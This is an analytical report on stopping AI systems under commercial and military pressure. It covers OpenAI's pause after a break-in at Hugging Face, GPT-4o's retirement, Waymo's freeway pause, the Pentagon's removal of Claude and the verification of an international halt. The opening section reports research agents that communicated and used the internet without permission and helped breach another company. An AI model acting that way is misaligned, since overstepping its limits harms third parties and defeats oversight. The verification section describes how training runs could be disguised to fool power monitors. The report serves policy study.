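OpenAI accepted in July that one of its systems had done something dangerous, but it took a while to stop it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The managers who handled the outage didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. A security alert on 19 July led staff to start shutting down the tests, and on 20 July they connected the activity to a break-in that Hugging Face had already disclosed.

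Poor communication explains this delay better than fear of a rival does. The people with the authority to stop the tests didn't understand the danger, so they never had to weigh it against the drawbacks of stopping. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In the long term, it aims to have monitoring systems shut down severe cases automatically, which would also take the decision away from managers with deadlines to meet.

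The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype. OpenAI reported in its running account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026) that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it. The prototype had no customers, so OpenAI lost no sales. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, had played a smaller part in the break-in, and the company kept it available. OpenAI explained that the tests had run without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two versions differently, although OpenAI was measuring the safety of its own product.

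For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that the pause included some training of Astra, its next major model. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller ones continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, and that work on customer products continued.

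OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra "may meet" the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The length and extent of the pause are known only from OpenAI's own statements. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but they covered what the agents did from 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), before OpenAI began to respond.

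The new safeguards add about 20% to the computing that parts of OpenAI's training require. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also admitted to "delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said on 7 August it was slowing Astra's release. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September for a limited set of organisations, with ordinary subscribers due to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that only a small group of testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. The release was therefore probably delayed by a matter of weeks.

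OpenAI paused while its main rival, Anthropic, carried on. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for falling behind would be especially damaging. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Sam Altman as saying that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum".

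OpenAI's two-week pause in some training is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that nobody can risk stopping first. But the company kept all its income, and a break-in that had alarmed customers and legislators gave it a commercial reason to be seen taking care. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in the announcement for tools to coordinate this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries", which suggests that he saw limits to what one company could do.

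### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with harmful ideas. The company began to reverse the update three days later, without any government ordering it to. The previous version was still available, so ChatGPT kept working throughout and users had little reason to leave.

Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI withdrew the whole model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT as it launched GPT-5. It did so for commercial reasons rather than safety. Many users had grown attached to the older model's manner and protested loudly. The next day Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers and admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of its qualities mattered to people. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API had never lost access.

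Users still wanted the old model, even though its successor came from the same company and did better on most tests. Measuring dependence only by whether a replacement could do the same work would not have captured this preference. Rivals mattered indirectly, because a subscriber's threat to cancel is more serious when the subscriber can switch to a competitor.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and did not bring it back. The company gave low use as its reason, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had so many users that this was still a large number of people, and some of them protested again. By then, families had also sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged delusions and suicide.

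Dependence on GPT-4o had shrunk in the meantime, although Collingridge would have expected it to grow. OpenAI had spent six months improving the replacement, and new users started with that instead. A provider that has time can make retiring a system less disruptive. In an emergency, it would have to withdraw the model while people still relied on it, as OpenAI did in August.

### Waymo's freeway pause

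Driverless taxis are a different kind of AI system, but Waymo also has competitors and customers who depend on its service. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

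California could regulate only its own roads, so Waymo could have kept using freeways in other states. It knows where its cars are, whereas Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Waymo probably judged that the same software might make the same mistake elsewhere, and that a serious crash in another state would harm it more than some slower journeys. If so, the prospect of losing its permission to operate gave it a commercial reason to stop in those states too.

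The pause left most of the business running. Waymo's cars stayed on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, and passengers could take a longer route or call a human driver. But stopping a system doesn't remove the risks of whatever people use instead, and calling a human driver may have its own dangers. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, though the figure comes from the company and isn't specific to freeways.

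### What stayed on

| What stopped | Who decided | What customers could still use | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | The previous version | Permanently |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Days, for paying subscribers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | Newer models | Permanently |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Older Claude models and rivals' models | 19 days |
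| Some OpenAI training, summer 2026 | OpenAI | All its products | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | California, then Waymo | Rides on city streets | Still paused in mid-November |

In each of these cases, customers could use something similar instead, usually from the same company. None of the companies had to switch off its whole service, and none gave up most of its income. We can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about stopping one model or one activity, but almost nothing about a shutdown that leaves a hospital or a bank without any AI.

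The sample is also biased, because a company that withdraws a product has to tell its customers, while one that considers withdrawing a product and decides not to can keep quiet. These cases can show that companies sometimes stop a system despite competition, but not how often competition leads them to keep one running.

Commercial pressure affected how long systems stayed off. Users got GPT-4o back within days because they complained, and Anthropic negotiated daily to restore its models. Once someone had decided to stop a system, the technical work took hours or, at most, days.

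### Promises to pause

Before any of these events, the leading developers had written down when they would stop. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development threatened a global catastrophe.

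Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, if the company found that a deployed model had passed a danger threshold and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, even temporary ones, it would replace the model with a less capable one. But Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that its own model would then add little to the total risk. Rodriguez describes a similar clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's release, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

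These clauses write the race argument into the companies' own rules. They are easier to defend when the risk is misuse that a rival's model already makes possible than when the risk is loss of control, because each additional system adds to the danger of losing control.

Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the revised policy, *Time* reported, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in a close race can always doubt that it is leading, which makes the commitment weakest when competitors are close.

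OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development of a model that reached the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had paused only some of its training and kept smaller runs going. Within a month it released Astra, the first model it had formally rated critical. OpenAI kept its promise only if the new safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. Even so, it slowed down when its rules called for it, although Anthropic had declined to.

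Anthropic's conduct is harder to predict from its written policy. Four months after giving up its pledge, it refused an informal request to withdraw Fable 5, but in November it delayed training its next model, though no pledge required it to.

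## Whether armed forces can switch off systems they rely on

The companies that withdrew AI systems in 2025 and 2026 could offer their customers similar ones and had time to win back those who left, but an army that switches off a system during a war may lose soldiers the same day.

Armed forces use AI in weapons, such as drones that steer themselves to a target, and in software that sorts intelligence and helps staff plan operations. A weapon can be hard to stop because its operator has lost contact with it. An administrator can shut down the computers that run planning software, so the software stays on mainly because staff need it.

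### What war changes

In a war, an army that switches off a system it relies on gives its opponent an immediate advantage. Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia and turned to cheap drones, which by one estimate cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If a software fault forced Ukraine to ground its drones for a week, Russian troops could attack in that time, and Ukraine would struggle to replace the drones with artillery. The 70% figure reflects Ukraine's dependence on drones, which is greater than its dependence on AI because people fly most of these drones by remote control.

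Some attacks also arrive too fast for people to review each decision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, normally requires senior officials to approve weapons that choose their own targets. But it exempts some that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and can step in.

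Human supervision doesn't always prevent an automated weapon's mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The batteries had human crews, but the crews had very little time to find out that the computer was wrong.

A remote off switch needs a working connection. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a pilot who loses the link can't aim the drone or call it off. Engineers have responded with on-board software that keeps the drone heading for its target after the link fails. As this software improves, an army loses less by using drones without a link, even though it can't order them to stop. The link is also a weakness, because an enemy who learned to imitate the stop signal could ground a whole fleet.

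Armies can get around jamming without making their drones more autonomous. Both sides fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until the end of the flight. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so an army that wants to strike further away still has a reason to let the software take over.

Losing contact with one small attack drone poses a limited danger, because its flight is short and its commander can still decide not to launch the next one. For decades, soldiers have also fired missiles they couldn't recall. The danger is greater with a weapon that can search for targets for many hours, or with a large group launched together, because more can go wrong before anyone regains control.

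### The duty to keep an off switch

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to have clear procedures for trained operators to turn those functions on and off. It also repeats a principle the Pentagon adopted for all its AI in 2020, which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The Department of Defense lists jamming among the causes of failure that designers have to plan for. A weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get instructions, so its designers have to build in the limit before launch, for example with a timer. Such a limit acts as a kind of off switch that works without a radio, but it can't respond to anything the commander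 learns after launch.

How much review a weapon needs depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target. A drone that only steers itself to a target its pilot has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if jamming prevents anyone from calling it off. A drone that could choose a new target itself counts as autonomous and, unless an exemption applies, needs approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before use. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which commanders are most likely to claim in wartime.

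The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon. The 2020 principle still applies to an intelligence program, but staff can come to rely on one that has had none of the directive's reviews.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth until 3 September to update it and told him to review it every year after that. The order pushes for faster adoption of AI, but it requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which could mean switching it off or only adjusting it.

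Outside the United States, the main text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agree that they should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system. The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither Russia nor China was among the first states to endorse it. A UN group of government experts in Geneva had a mandate into 2026 to work out elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding rule.

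Congress could make parts of the American policy harder to waive. In the summer of 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would put some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share its safety tests with Congress.

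### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has set priorities that are hard to reconcile with stopping a system that might be faulty. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January, Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", so "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

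This states premises 1 and 2 of the race argument as policy. Hegseth did not estimate either risk. His judgement may be right for a tool that drafts reports, where a mistake does little damage and a person can catch it. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that chooses targets, and the memorandum applies to the whole department.

Several of the secretary of defense's instructions affect how easily the armed forces could later do without AI. He told officials to review the funding of military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. Staff would practise working without AI in such exercises, so units that cut them would lose a fallback. The pressure to cut them would come from him rather than from competitors.

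Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find faults before people start to rely on a model. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than a statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it too.

One instruction, however, would make it easier to replace a faulty model. It requires military AI systems to have a modular design, so that the department can replace components as fast as companies release new ones. But like a firm's second AI provider, a modular design wouldn't help if every available model had the same fault.

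The armed forces are also building organisations around autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon plans to establish it by October 2027, although support in Congress looks doubtful. A four-star officer whose command exists to supply such systems would have an institutional reason to defend them.

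### Seven months to remove Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove an AI model that it was using in a war. The model, Anthropic's Claude, had been in government use since 2024, and Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on classified networks. In July 2025 it was one of four American companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

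The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, in line with a January memorandum in which Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights, and fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models weren't reliable enough and would endanger American troops and civilians. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told CNBC that the terms also ruled out managing battles and developing weapons, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

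On 27 February, after the talks failed, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two separate laws. But staff kept using Claude for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran until late September, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC. On 5 October, 220 days into the removal and more than five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

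The Pentagon wanted to stop using Anthropic's model but keep using AI. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. OpenAI's tools later spread through some departments. A former senior defence official told the BBC that when Hegseth first ordered the phase-out, there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

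Part of the difficulty was technical. Claude was embedded in the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs and the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed that "these things are not just plug and play". An administrator could presumably have revoked Claude's access in an afternoon, but making sure that the work could continue afterwards took months.

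The removal probably didn't need to take 220 days. The Pentagon didn't explain the delay, and officials may have been waiting for the courts, since the announcement came ten days after a ruling in their favour. They also had less reason to hurry than if a model were attacking their networks. They said the danger was that Claude might refuse to help during an operation, and analysts who are prepared for a refusal can do the work another way.

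Still, the case is good evidence for the argument from dependence. The government had formally called Claude a national security risk and signed up replacements, yet it used Claude through months of war. Whatever officials believed about the risk, they acted as if losing Claude at once would be worse than continuing to use it.

#### A fear that the system would stop

The courts disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation under one law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

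The appeals court's reasoning depended on whether the Pentagon could count on Claude to keep working. The law firm Steptoe reports in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission, and the judges found that fear reasonable.

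The government had dropped its stronger claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court was satisfied because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It adds that Anthropic had already resolved the earlier refusals.

The Pentagon worried that an AI system might stop working if a company objected to the mission or the model refused it. In response, NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore can't withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own, even for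 safety reasons.

An army has good reasons to insist that a supplier cannot switch off the army's systems without permission, since the supplier could be bribed, hacked or pressured into doing so. But the developer is often the first to learn about a fault in its model. If it found one in a system that soldiers were using, it would have to persuade officials who needed the system to let it act. The government kept its own power to stop models, and used it a week later when it ordered the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

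NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly break the policy, but it allows them to grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as "operational imperatives". An agency that couldn't manage without a supplier could therefore keep it despite having reason to distrust it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to Anthropic's request because it has overturned similar decisions in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work.

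Michael's account in November was narrower than the Pentagon's statement in October. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it wasn't using it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, so it is hard to be certain that the removal is complete, even after the official end date.

### Why commanders want weapons they can stop

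Many soldiers would say that an off switch makes a weapon more useful. A weapon that doesn't respond to orders can kill its own side, hit a target that brings another country into the war, or waste ammunition on decoys. Commanders also need to stop an attack when a ceasefire begins or civilians appear. They would expect an army that gave up control for speed to fight worse.

No treaty required the Pentagon to write Directive 3000.09, which first appeared in 2012. The 2023 version requires testers to show that an autonomous weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, asked Hegseth in June how the revised directive would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops. His office says he also asked whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with such weapons so that allies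 would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace.

Armed forces have also stopped using equipment they depended on. In December 2023 the US military grounded all its V-22 Osprey aircraft for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen. The Osprey isn't an AI system, but the decision shows that commanders will give up a valuable capability when it endangers their own people.

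The US armed forces grounded their Ospreys when few were needed in combat and other aircraft could do some of the work. But in Iraq in 2003, when the enemy was still firing missiles, the US Army kept using its Patriot batteries after they had shot down friendly aircraft.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same commander could reach both decisions. Suppose an air-defence system has a 1% chance each day of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and that shooting one down counts as a loss of 50. Running the system then has an expected loss of 0.5 a day. Without it, an enemy attack would cause a loss of 20. In a quiet period, when the chance of an attack is 1% a day, switching off has an expected loss of 0.2 a day, so the commander should switch the system off. In a war, when the chance is 30% a day, switching off has an expected loss of 6 a day, so the commander should keep the system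 on unless its daily chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft is above 12%.

So commanders can want an off switch and still decline to use it when fighting is heaviest. Their calculation also leaves out people they have no duty to protect. An army has a strong reason to stop a weapon that kills its own soldiers, but much less reason to stop one that works well for it while making a wider war more likely.

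Some evidence also suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in using their systems in operations, while three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. If nobody monitors a system, the army using it can't know to switch it off when it malfunctions. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

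### Tests that would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from deactivation tests, in which testers jam a weapon's link, give it a target it shouldn't attack, and record how often and how quickly it breaks off the attack by itself. They could then repeat the test with many weapons at once. Good results would support the view that armies can keep control of autonomous weapons without a radio link. The Pentagon is unlikely to publish such results in detail, because an enemy could learn how to trigger the shutdown. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon wouldn't discuss its reviews of particular weapons. It could still report pass rates for whole classes of weapon, or show the details to Congress in private, as the Senate bill would require.

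For planning and intelligence software, the best test would be an exercise in which a headquarters loses its AI without warning. Observers could measure how much longer staff took to find targets and plan operations, how many more mistakes they made, and whether they improved after a few days. If the headquarters did only slightly worse, dependence would be a weak reason to keep a dangerous system running. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether skills were fading. Armies already train for the loss of satellites and radios, and they would have a practical reason to run this exercise even if they never expected to switch the software off themselves, because an enemy might disable it.

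## Whether a halt across borders could be checked

A general can test how his own headquarters copes without AI, but he can't order the same test at a rival's headquarters. If two governments agreed to halt AI together, each would want evidence that the other had stopped. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to halt as long as the other does, the evidence wouldn't have to be perfect, though a government that greatly feared losing would need to be surer.

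How hard it is to get that evidence depends on what the governments promise. They might promise not to train any large new model, to stop serving a particular model, or to make sure no copy of that model runs anywhere.

### Training, serving and hiding

A promise not to train frontier models is the easiest to check, because training one is a large industrial project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider checks on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer rules against dangerous AI itself, but they think people understand the dangers too poorly to write such rules, so they use large training runs as a stand-in.

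To check that a company no longer serves a particular model, inspectors have to find out which models its data centres are running. Anyone can see that a public service has closed, but Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products would miss private uses, such as cyberattacks or research inside the company. A dishonest operator might also recognise the testers and answer them with a different model. Heavy power use would not prove that the company is breaking the halt, because the same chips can be running permitted models.

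A hidden copy is even harder to find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a 12-metre shipping container can hold 100 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison for AI computing. If each copy needed 16 such chips, the container could run six copies at once.

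A few hidden copies would matter more to rivals who fear a military disadvantage than to rivals who fear losing business. A company can't secretly serve millions of customers, because the customers would know. Even imperfect checks could therefore reassure a company that its rival wasn't taking its business. An army or an intelligence agency doesn't need customers and might need only a few copies, so the same checks would do much less to reassure a rival government.

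One simple way to check that a data centre isn't running a forbidden model is to switch off the whole building. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that operators power down any chips whose work inspectors can't verify, and that inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off. But this also stops every harmless service on those chips. An operator could instead stop one model and leave the rest running, but inspectors would find that much harder to confirm.

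### Finding the chips

A chip register would record each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Governments could keep such a register for new chips because few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production if tracking failed.

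Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

American export controls are the nearest thing to a trial of chip tracking, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. One percent of those 660,000 could run about 400 copies of a model that needed 16 H100s per copy.

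Chips could also report their location. Each would answer a message with a reply signed by a secret key stored inside the chip, and the time the reply took to arrive would limit how far away the chip could be. This would reveal only a rough position, without inspectors having to visit. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere, and knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing.

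Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres. The method works well for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on such small buildings. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with only 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* has already used the method on large sites, as an independent check on permits and company announcements.

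A state that deliberately hid its chips could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could conceivably train a model on 100,000 chips under the sea. Repairs would be so hard and the costs so high that only secrecy could justify doing so. Other countries might notice the orders for pressure vessels or the ships laying power cables.

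In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the 2025 treaty, considers whether a state could hide a training run another way, by spreading it over many small sites. The state would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any technician might reveal the operation. These defences work because secret training is such a large operation. Running a finished model would take only one small site and a few loyal staff.

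### Watching what the chips do

A power meter can pick up the rhythm of AI training. Thousands of chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the cycle even when its speed changes. Given five minutes of simulated readings, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

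Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm of training. The best was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid training in 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small-scale test, training with this disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. But the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. Some permitted work has a similar rhythm and would set off false alarms, and an operator could install batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the signal.

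A sensor closer to the chip can pick up more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the chip's permitted work. Software then flagged anything that looked different from that record, without being trained to recognise cheating. It caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in the test, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

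An operator could defeat this method by cheating while inspectors made the original recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor also raised no alarm on permitted work, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Both experiments treat running a finished model as permitted work. They show that a power sensor may be able to distinguish training a model from running one, but they don't test whether it could distinguish a forbidden model from a permitted one.

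*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes using network taps to check an operator's claims about which models it has run. The taps would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passed through. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. Staff there could rerun each request on the model the operator said it had used and see whether the answer matched. If one record in 1,000 was false, checking 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record.

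Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. Reruns don't always reproduce an answer exactly, which leaves some room to cheat. An operator might also send data out by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that taps have to intercept all or almost all communication with the chips. Taps also can't reveal anything about a data centre that inspectors don't know exists.

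The chips themselves could keep records. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that could prove how much computing a training run used and which safety tests the developer ran. Some existing hardware can also run a model in a sealed environment and certify that the model produced a given answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the main AI providers don't offer such certificates with their services but could adapt the hardware within two or three years if a regulator required it.

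Checking a halt requires evidence that no chip ran the forbidden model, but a certificate shows only what one chip did. A company could certify a million answers from a permitted model while running the forbidden one on other hardware. China would also have to trust chips that American companies design, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this method.

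### Inspectors, informants and secrets

Inspectors can count chips against the register, look for unlisted cables and make sure nobody has tampered with the sensors. They can't visit a site they don't know about, but an agreement could let them demand access at short notice to a site they suspect.

A whistleblower could reveal a hidden copy that no sensor would find. Baker and colleagues think governments could start whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with relatively little preparation, but that success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. Spies can work without the other side's consent, but a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source.

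Some critics expect China to cheat whatever verification method is used. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants an AI agreement because American companies would obey it while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese ones didn't. If China does intend to cheat, that is as much a reason to demand good verification as to refuse an agreement. But whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American violations than Chinese ones, because a Chinese engineer who went to a journalist or a court would take a far greater risk than an American one.

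Each method also exposes something that the inspected country would rather keep secret:

| Method | What a rival might learn | How far anyone had tried it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | How much computing a country has, and where to sabotage it | Export controls, which smugglers evaded |
| Power sensors | When and how often a company trains models | One chip in a laboratory, plus simulated data centres |
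| Network taps | Customers' data and details of the model, if the secure facility leaks | A design |
| Records kept by chips | Model sizes and training methods, if the chip is insecure | Some security features are on sale |
| Inspectors | The layout of a site and its equipment | Nuclear arms control |
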